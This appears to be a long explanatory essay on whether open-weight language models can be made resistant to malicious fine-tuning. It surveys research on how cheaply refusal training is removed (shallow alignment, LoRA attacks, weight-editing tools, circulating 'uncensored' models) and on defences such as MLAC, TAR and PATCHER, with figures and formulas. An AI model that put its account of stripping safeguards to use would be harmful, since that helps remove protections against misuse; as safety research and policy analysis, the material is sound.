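# Fine-tune-proofing and safeguards as reasons for keeping frontier AI weights closed

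## What does it mean to fine-tune-proof a released model?

An AI language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which together hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the file, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with Kimi K3 and OpenAI does with gpt-oss-120b. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that belong to the developer or its hosting partners, and everyone else uses it by sending text in and getting text back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while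 others control your interaction with it.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases developers advertise as open include the weights but leave out the training data or the full code. The missing parts hardly matter for misuse, because nobody needs the original training data to modify a finished model. Licences forbid some uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider them hard to enforce, citing the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

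The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program measures how far the model's prediction is from the wanted answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts. Before release, developers use fine-tuning for refusal training, in which they teach a model to decline harmful requests by training it on such requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal training as the industry's predominant measure against misuse. Because refusal training works through small changes to the weights, further small changes can undo it. Malicious fine-tuning aims to remove the refusals or to make the model better at a harmful task.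 To fine-tune-proof a model is to prepare its weights before release so that malicious fine-tuning fails, costs too much, or ruins the model.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. Other safeguards operate outside the model. They include filters on what users type and what the model answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and rules about who may have an account. A company that runs its own model can use both kinds, but once the weights are public, users can avoid the external safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think it is worth publishing a filter alongside the weights, but a user who runs the model at home can leave the filter off. Access rules also stop working because, as *The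 Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes, open weights are by definition broadly accessible.

A developer can also correct a hosted model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found the updated model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, existing copies would still work.

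So for an open-weight model, almost everything rests on what the developer managed to build into the weights.

### What the attacker may do

A security claim needs a threat model, which states who attacks, with what means, and what counts as success. In the threat model that most of this research shares, the developer acts only once, before release, while the attacker holds the weights and afterwards chooses the data, the training method, the step size and the length of training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer cannot answer a longer attack by training the defence for longer, because the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the finished model. A defence therefore has to hold against longer attacks than its developers tested.

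*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) limits the attacker in one way, by assuming that nobody will spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost, since someone with that much computing power could train a model without safeguards from scratch. That assumption seems right, and it means that any defence of this sort can stop people from getting a dangerous model cheaply but can't stop a rich state that wants one.

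Fine-tuning is only one way to attack a released model. Someone with the weights can also delete selected parts of the network or interfere with its internal activity while it runs, neither of which requires training. The word "tampering" covers all of these methods, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks on both weights and internal activity. A model could in principle be fine-tune-proof and still be vulnerable to the other methods, so fine-tune-proofing is necessary but not sufficient for tamper resistance.

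Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues therefore separate the problem of whether an average user will break the safeguards by accident from the problem of whether any adversary can break them on purpose. When the feared harm is a biological weapon, the second problem is what matters, because a single success may be enough to cause it.

### When an attack succeeds

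Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, because a model that answers every harmful request with gibberish is of no use to a criminal. A defence can therefore succeed by preventing either outcome.

To write this down, let θ stand for the released weights and a(θ) for the weights after an attack a. Let H be a score for harmfulness and C a score for capability. A model resists tampering up to a budget B if

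**for every attack a with cost(a) ≤ B: H(a(θ)) < h or C(a(θ)) < c**

where h is the level of harmfulness that the developer refuses to accept and c is the level of capability below which the model is no longer worth having.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, with h = 0.2 and c = 0.5, and an attacked model scores 0.80 for harmfulness and 0.26 for capability. (These numbers are invented.) By the definition, the defence held, because the model's capability is below c. If the capability test consists of four-option questions, 0.26 is about what guessing would earn, so the attack has ruined the model. Someone who looked only at the harmfulness score would report that the defence had collapsed. With the same harmfulness score and a capability score of 0.64, the defence would have failed completely.

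Real measurements show the same divergence. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with the VAA defence, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. In another, on Llama-2 with the Vaccine defence, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 0.451 to 0.537. The second run produced a model an attacker could use, while the first produced one of little use.

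Under this definition, a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, as Tamirisa and colleagues observe, because no cheap attack will make noise both harmful and capable. The definition therefore needs a condition on the model before any attack: it must be harmless and still about as good at ordinary work as the undefended version. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to set out what a defence must achieve, calls this stability and lists two more conditions. The defence should work against harmful examples that the developer never saw, since attackers will bring their own, and the model should ideally remain trainable for harmless purposes. The paper treats the last condition as optional, but meeting it has a practical benefit as well as helping legitimate users. If the defence also blocks a law firm's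 harmless fine-tuning, plenty of people with no bad intentions will have a motive to find out how to remove it.

The verdict can also depend on how h and c are set. *Immunization* recommends setting h at the harmfulness of the original safeguarded model before any attack. It mentions a softer standard, that the defended model should end up less harmful than an undefended one after a successful attack, but does not count that as an actual defence. For capability, Hossain and colleagues allow the attacker a loss of at most 10 per cent, relative to the unattacked model, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they relaxed this to 20 per cent, they found more harmful models, with marked jumps for two of the smaller ones. They also acknowledge that an attacker may not need general capability. Someone who wants help with a single task might not care if the model gets worse at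 unrelated ones, and for that person c is set too high.

The definition is very hard to verify because it has to hold "for every attack", and nobody can run every attack. Equivalently, a model resists a budget B exactly when the smallest budget any attack needs to leave it both harmful and capable is greater than B. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make this idea precise by counting the training updates an attacker needs before the model's average error on a harmful data set falls to a chosen level. For a family of attacks, they use the count for the fastest one. A guarantee, which they call a certificate, is a lower bound on that count that holds for every attack in the family. A bound shown for a single recipe applies only to that recipe. They count only updates, so anything the attacker does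 to the weights before training starts has to be accounted for separately.

Qi and colleagues draw a sensible comparison to burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it can never be opened. Similarly, a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little unless it specifies what tools the attacker has and how long the model withstands them.

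### Three different goals

People who talk about making open weights safe may have any of three things in mind.

Developers may want the model to keep refusing harmful requests, even though it still contains the dangerous knowledge. The natural measure is how often the model complies with such requests after an attack.

They may instead want the model to lack the knowledge, whether the developer kept it out of the training data or removed it with later training. Refusal rates are then the wrong measure, because a model that knows nothing about pathogens might agree to help and give useless answers. Tamirisa and colleagues instead use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, an exam whose 3,668 multiple-choice questions test expert-level knowledge close to hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. In the formula, H becomes the exam score.

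Or they may want removing the safeguard to take more resources than an attacker will spend. This goal can apply to refusals or to missing knowledge. *Immunization* distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of training pushes the model past the limit, from weak resistance, where enough training does but the attacker runs out of budget first. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced one of the early defences, aims for weak resistance by trying to maximise the smallest number of training steps that a successful attack needs.

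Meeting one goal does not guarantee meeting the next. Rosati and colleagues, for instance, argue that the absence of harmful information at release cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it. An attack that takes many steps is also not necessarily expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can at best make the job "sufficiently onerous". If they are right, the term "fine-tune-proofing" overstates what defences can do, and the debate should be about the size of B.

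### Terms, and the argument for closure

Researchers discuss "fine-tune-proofing", which is not a standard term, as tamper resistance or durable safeguards. Qi and colleagues define durable safeguards as those that an attacker cannot remove by modifying the weights, or can remove only with significantly more difficulty.

"Safety surface" is not a standard term either. The established term is "attack surface", meaning the places where an attacker can try to get in. Here, "safety surface" has a wider meaning that covers all the points where a developer can apply, monitor, correct or withdraw safeguards, and where an attacker can try to defeat them. The term is useful because releasing a model changes what both can do. The developer of a hosted model can use account controls, filters, logs, patches and the off switch, while an outside attacker can mostly just send the model text (some companies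 also sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives attackers another way in). Once the model is released, the developer has only the safeguards that were in the file on the day of release, and an attacker can change any of the weights.

The case for keeping dangerous models closed is that people who download a model can remove the safeguards in its weights and ignore the ones around it, and nobody can recall the file. Releasing a model therefore permanently releases the version without safeguards, and if that version would be dangerous, the weights should stay closed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave these premises in a post that Anthropic published in July 2026. He wrote that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights, use is very difficult to monitor, and a release cannot be withdrawn. He did not conclude that governments should ban American businesses from using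 open-weight models, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had argued in a letter that month that policymakers should not prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that they granted that the risks are "real and distinct" but held that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

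The argument also needs two premises that its short form leaves out. The safeguards on a hosted model have to work much better than those in a released file, or closing the weights adds little protection. The model with its safeguards removed also has to give attackers something they could not already download elsewhere. The short form's own first premise, that released safeguards can be removed, is true of present techniques, but a good enough defence would overturn it. Because release is permanent, which is the short form's second premise, such a defence would have to withstand attacks invented after release, with no chance of a patch.

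## How easily are a released model's safeguards removed today?

Anyone can get a version of a released model without its refusals, within minutes for many models and within about a week for some of the largest. This costs between nothing and a few thousand dollars. Developers build most of a model's abilities first, then make a small change near the end to add the refusals.

### Why a little training undoes refusals

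A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it, so the opening words of an answer influence the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusal training mostly changes those opening words and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. They call this shallow safety alignment.

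Researchers put 330 harmful requests to small models from Meta and Google. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the same model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers made the base version begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure dropped to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it dropped from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Adding those five words reduced harmful answers nearly as much as refusal training does, without changing any weights.

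They also measured where in an answer the two versions of a model differ. They took a harmful request x and a harmful answer y that they had prepared, showed both versions the request and the answer's first k − 1 tokens, and compared the probabilities that each version gave to the possible next tokens:

**D(k) = KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )**

Here π stands for a version's probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. D(k) was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after them, so once a harmful answer is under way, the refusal-trained version continues it much as the base version would. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

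The usual training methods make this shortcut easy. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. When developers train by reward instead, the model soon refuses from the first word. It then almost never produces the harmful text that would follow a different opening, so the training has little to penalise.

Fine-tuning makes its biggest corrections where the model's prediction is furthest from the training example. With harmful examples, that is at the start of the answer, where the model predicts "I cannot" but the example says something else. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5 per cent of test requests. That rose to 22.4 per cent after two updates to the weights, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after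 six.

They claim only that shallowness is a likely cause of this weakness, and these experiments used models that are small and old by today's standards. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) offers some newer support. It compares a standard training method with one that presents the examples in stages, and finds that the staged version suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and the 100th token, where the effect of standard training has typically faded. Shallow refusals therefore look like an avoidable product of the usual training. But deeper refusals still leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can try to get at it.

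### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Researchers knew that safeguards were fragile before anyone had a good explanation for it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model available through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, on several small data sets. The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests whose answers received the most harmful grade, before and after fine-tuning. The starting values vary because each data set had its own standing instructions to the model.

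| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful (highest of several runs) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless general-purpose set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

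Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates for Llama. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the models to refuse harmful requests.

The two bottom rows show safeguards lost by accident. After one pass of fine-tuning on ordinary questions and helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with nearly a third of the harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may lose its refusals while it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with them. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened the refusals further. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts could weaken the refusals in the same way and never notice, since its normal work wouldn't reveal the change.

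GPT-4 graded these answers against the developers' usage policies. A top grade means the model complied with a forbidden request, but it doesn't establish that any instructions it gave would have worked.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a larger model, the most capable open-weight one at the time of its release. They spent under $200, including generating the training examples, and used one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests. The altered one refused 5, and a person read every answer to confirm the count. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of everyday reasoning. The safeguard failed completely by the earlier definition.

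Their method froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on. An add-on of that size, trained on a modest set of examples, could hardly have taught the model everything it was then willing to discuss, which fits the view of refusal training as a thin layer over abilities that remain intact. The altered model also mostly stopped refusing requests that infringe copyright, a category the training set did not contain. Clever wording was much less effective. A simple phrasing trick still left the original Llama 2 models refusing 35 to 55 per cent of requests, while the altered 7B and 70B models refused none.

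The computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). The paper reports removing it from Meta's Llama 3 70B with standard methods in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the smaller 8B version in half an hour on a free cloud service. The changes can be saved as an add-on file of under 100 megabytes that works on any copy of the same model, so once one person has made the file, others only need to download it.

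### Altered models in circulation

By 2026, removing refusals no longer required any expertise. In May, the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, examined altered models from Meta and Google. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times, reports that the Financial Times used a freely available program to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. Google said the technique is a known challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment.

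The program's developer told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he benefits if the numbers of models and downloads look large. The 13 million downloads may come from far fewer people, since one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly.

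In the same month, NPR reported in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed over 6,000 altered models, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR gives no source for the count. It covers only models altered by the method that the free program automates, so adding it to the 3,500 would probably count some models twice. NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that models altered by this method outnumber those altered in other ways.

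The method edits the model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, with no training on harmful examples. A defence that only blocks malicious fine-tuning would therefore miss what is now the most common way to remove safeguards.

The number of people who use these models to do harm is much harder to find out, because the models run on users' own computers, where no company monitors them. NPR reported only anecdotes: accounts on X that described making pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended the free program to another who wanted help with scam calls. The models also have legitimate uses. Alice's chief executive mentions cybersecurity research, and an NCITE scientist says that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

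Size no longer gives much protection either. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of the strongest open-weight models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of that risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The weights came out on 25 August 2026, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Six days later, a Palo Alto startup launched a version without the refusals. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the startup's marketing claim that the model's reasoning and coding skills carry over unchanged. The startup keeps some limits and says its models won't write text that describes child sexual abuse or self-harm.

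Anthropic, which sells closed models and so competes with Z.ai, made its own altered version of GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the unaltered model refused about as often as Anthropic's models do, while the altered one refused 6 per cent of harmful requests. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, though accounts differ on whether that covered the full model or the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* adds that the altered model matched the original on science questions and lost only a few per cent on some of the cyber tests. These measurements come from a competitor, but they lend the startup's claim some support.

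The $4,400 cost of altering the model is far more than the $2.50 of 2024, probably mostly because newer models are so much larger. A criminal group could still easily afford it, and running the model may cost more than altering it. Tom's Hardware estimates that the eight processors needed for the full GLM-5.3 rent for about $30 an hour, and that producing 100 million tokens on them would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. It considers this running cost perhaps the biggest hurdle for an attacker. The startup's customers avoid that hurdle because they can use the altered model through a web browser. SC Media (2026) reports that the company does not yet have robust identity checks.

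### What removing refusals gives an attacker

Some harms require only a model that doesn't refuse. In the Financial Times test, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, and such text is itself harmful. Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries most about altered chatbots encouraging people. He describes chatbots that respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb, which could push an isolated person further.

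Removing refusals gives a model no knowledge or skill that it lacked before, so a model without them may still be unable to help someone build a weapon that kills many people. Toxicology references print lethal doses, and a person who knows one still has to obtain the poison and deliver it. Lermen and colleagues, who had reason to stress the danger, said the models of their day had limited scope for misuse. The sample answers they published include a fake news article claiming that smoking is harmless and advice on manipulating a partner, which are nasty but far from mass harm.

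An altered model's abilities therefore depend on those of the original model. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model must take full control of a program by exploiting a flaw in it. Tom's Hardware reports that the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none of the tasks, so an attacker who removed their refusals would still have a model that failed. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent, against 6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. In another test, which asks for complete working attacks on Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict it to trusted defenders. The reassurance that Lermen and colleagues could give in 2023 no longer holds, at least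 for attacks on software.

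## How do training methods try to make safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Ordinary refusal training shapes how a model behaves when it is released, without accounting for later fine-tuning. Researchers who want safeguards to last plan for an attacker fine-tuning the model, and look for weights that will either stay safe after the attacker changes them or stop being useful.

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen published methods by which of two outcomes they mainly aim at, either of which defeats a fine-tuning attack. Anchoring methods are meant to stop harmful training from working. Self-destruction methods let it work but are meant to make it ruin the model's other abilities.

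The methods are easiest to compare by what each one optimises. The technical term for the error that training reduces is loss. The harmful loss L_h is the loss on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, and an attacker fine-tunes the model to lower it. The capability loss L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks, which the attacker would like to keep low. The safety loss L_s is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals. Ordinary safety training looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

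**L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)**

All fifteen methods build on this sum. Zloczower and colleagues find that they do so in four ways, which they call templates.

| Template | What the defender plans for | Strategy | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | A simulated attack | Anchoring (CTRAP: self-destruction) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP |
| Robust basin | The worst small change to the model | Anchoring | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
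| Information removal | An attacker who reuses what the model knows | Anchoring | RepNoise |
| Coupling trap | An attacker who follows the harmful loss downhill | Self-destruction | SEAM, SDD |

The remaining method, KT-IPA, combines information removal with look-ahead.

### Attacking a copy during training

The most direct way to prepare for an attack is to carry one out. In a look-ahead defence, the defender repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, checks how the copy turned out, and adjusts the original so that the next attack will go worse:

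**L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)**

D_h is the set of harmful examples, SimAttack is the simulated fine-tuning, θ′ is the weights of the attacked copy, and R is a penalty on that copy, scaled by λ. The method is an anchoring defence if R is high when the copy has stopped refusing, and a self-destruction defence if R is high when the copy still works on harmless tasks. CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting copy to answer everyday dialogue with a fixed error token.

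A model with a single weight, θ, can illustrate one update, using invented numbers. Suppose the safety loss is zero when θ is 3 or more, and (3 − θ)² when θ is below 3. Ordinary refusal training raises θ to 3 and stops there because the loss is then zero. The defender then simulates an attack on a copy of the model, which lowers the copy's weight by 2. The copy now has θ′ = 1 and a safety loss of (3 − 1)² = 4, so its refusals are gone.

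The defender uses this loss as the penalty R, with λ = 1. Its slope at θ′ = 1 is −2 × (3 − 1) = −4, which means that raising the weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.25, the update is

**θ_new = 3 − 0.25 × (−4) = 4**

The defender measured the slope on the attacked copy but applied the correction to the original. The released model refuses as well with its weight at 4 as it did at 3, but the same simulated fine-tuning now takes the weight to 2 and leaves a safety loss of 1 instead of 4. Further updates bring the weight close to 5, where the attack no longer damages the refusals.

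An attacker who trains for twice as long might lower the weight by 4, from 5 to 1. The safety loss would then be 4, and both values would match the undefended model's after the short attack. The defence has doubled the training time the attack needs, which is useful only if the attacker can't train for that long.

The need to preserve capability also limits the defender. If the model gets worse at ordinary work as its weight moves away from 3, with a capability loss of (θ − 3)², the two losses balance at θ = 4, and the defender has to accept some damage to the model and some weakness under attack. Real models have billions of weights and much more complicated losses, but their developers face the same compromise.

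### The first self-destructing models

The approach began with *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which introduced meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), a method meant to make a model no more useful to an attacker than an untrained one. Despite the paper's title, Zloczower and colleagues classify MLAC as an anchoring defence, because it is intended to stop the attacker from teaching the model the harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

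In each round of MLAC, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. MLAC records the loss on that task along the way, then changes the original weights to raise the average of those losses while keeping the loss on a desired task low. It also trains the attacker's prediction layer and tunes the attacker's step size, so that the defence isn't trained against a weak attacker.

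Simply maximising the attacker's error can backfire. If a model always gives the wrong answer to a two-way question, anyone can get the right answer by picking the other option. Henderson and colleagues therefore measure the error after the simulated attacker has recalibrated the predictions.

The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small text classifier. The desired task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the task to block was identifying the person's gender, a stand-in for a repressive government picking out members of a minority. The researchers first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender from ten examples.

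After 50,000 rounds of defence, the researchers gave the attacker 50 attempts with different settings. They let the attacker choose among these attempts using the same data later used for scoring, which favours the attacker. The defended model still did about as badly as a randomly initialised one at every size of attack data set tested. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during the defence was enough to keep performance near random against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which scrubs information from the model without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect on the attacker's final score.

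The defended model remained good at identifying professions, but MLAC trains on that task, so Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours MLAC. They leave open whether a model could keep many abilities at once. The model they defended, BERT-tiny, had few abilities to lose, and blocking one classification task is much easier than making a chatbot useless to a weapon-maker without harming its knowledge of biology.

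### TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) extended training against simulated attacks to a modern chat model. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to keep the model from answering the expert-level questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy exam.

Training begins with an ordinary safeguard that does not need to survive an attack. It pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random patterns. This alone reduces the score on the biology part of the exam to 27.3 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raise it back to 61.6 per cent on average.

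Then come 750 rounds of tamper-resistance training. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. The defender measures a penalty at several points along the attack, as well as a second loss on harmless text, and updates the original weights:

**θ_new = θ − η(λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂)**

Here g₁ is the gradient of the penalty (its slope with respect to every weight), and g₂ is the gradient of the loss on harmless text. η is the step size, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful. The loss on harmless text includes a term that keeps the model's internal activity close to what it was before this stage.

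As in the one-weight example, the method measures g₁ on the attacked copies and applies it to the original. This is an approximation because changing the original would also change the course of the attack. Calculating that effect exactly would require tracing every simulated step backwards through a model with billions of weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the choice of penalty. When they trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, the loss spiked in the first few steps of the attack, and then the attacker quickly recovered. So they instead rewarded high entropy, training the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads hazardous text after an attack. The attacker's loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

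They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which varied in data, step size, batch size and training method. Most ran for 500 steps. The table gives average exam scores in per cent. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge, and "other knowledge" is the pre-attack score on unrelated MMLU subjects.

| Hazardous subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks | Other knowledge, no defence → TAR |
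|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods, but the model's score on unrelated knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few developers would accept in a product that has to compete. A lower λ₁ makes this drop smaller. When Tamirisa and colleagues cut it from 4 to 1 in the biology setting, the score on other knowledge recovered to 62.5 per cent, but the average score after attacks rose to 39.9.

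Models defended with TAR could still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Training the biology-defended model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent and its hazardous biology score by only two points. But when an attack failed to restore the hazardous knowledge, the attacked model usually did badly on other subjects too. TAR therefore works partly by damaging the model under attack, and a legitimate user whose data included some virology could end up with a broken model.

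TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at blocking knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get round refusals succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on average, against 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, so TAR is a poor choice for developers who want lasting refusals without weakening the model.

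Which attacks TAR resists also depends on which attacks were simulated during training. An earlier version reached 58.7 per cent on the biology exam when an attacker trained it first on harmless text and then on biology. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulation, the 500-step version reached only 29.7 per cent. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it also means that somebody has to find each weakness before release.

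They also had to correct their first results, because a software fault had caused the test attacks to present data in orders the model had already seen during its defence training. After the fix, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

### Longer simulated attacks

If a defence mostly covers the attacks simulated during training, an obvious remedy is to simulate longer ones. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, and each increase made the defence last longer. The obstacle is the compute required, because TAR runs a fresh attack for every update to the model. With 64 steps per attack, its 750 updates need 48,000 simulated steps.

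*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER that uses each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, δ, is the attack vector, which plays the part of the shift of −2 in the one-weight example. For the next 1,000 updates, the defender trains the model to refuse both as it stands and with δ added:

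**L_def(θ) = αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)**

L is the loss on a set of safe answers, and α, set to 0.5, divides the weight between the attacked and the unattacked model. The defender then simulates a new attack, and the cycle runs fifteen times. This produces 15,000 updates from 4,500 simulated attack steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for each update would have taken 4.5 million steps.

A reused vector gradually goes out of date because the model keeps changing after the vector is computed. The researchers show mathematically that, for small step sizes, this adds only a minor error to the gradient, but their measurements suggest the error may still matter. Attacks succeeded on 8.8 per cent of the requests in one test set when the vector was recomputed every 200 updates, and on 18.2 per cent when it was recomputed every 1,000 updates.

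The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The attacker trained all the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model fully answered after the attack, when the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, the same collection that the defence had used.

| Test set | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
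|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| BeaverTails | 38.8% | 18.1% |
| HEx-PHI | 58.6% | 26.5% |

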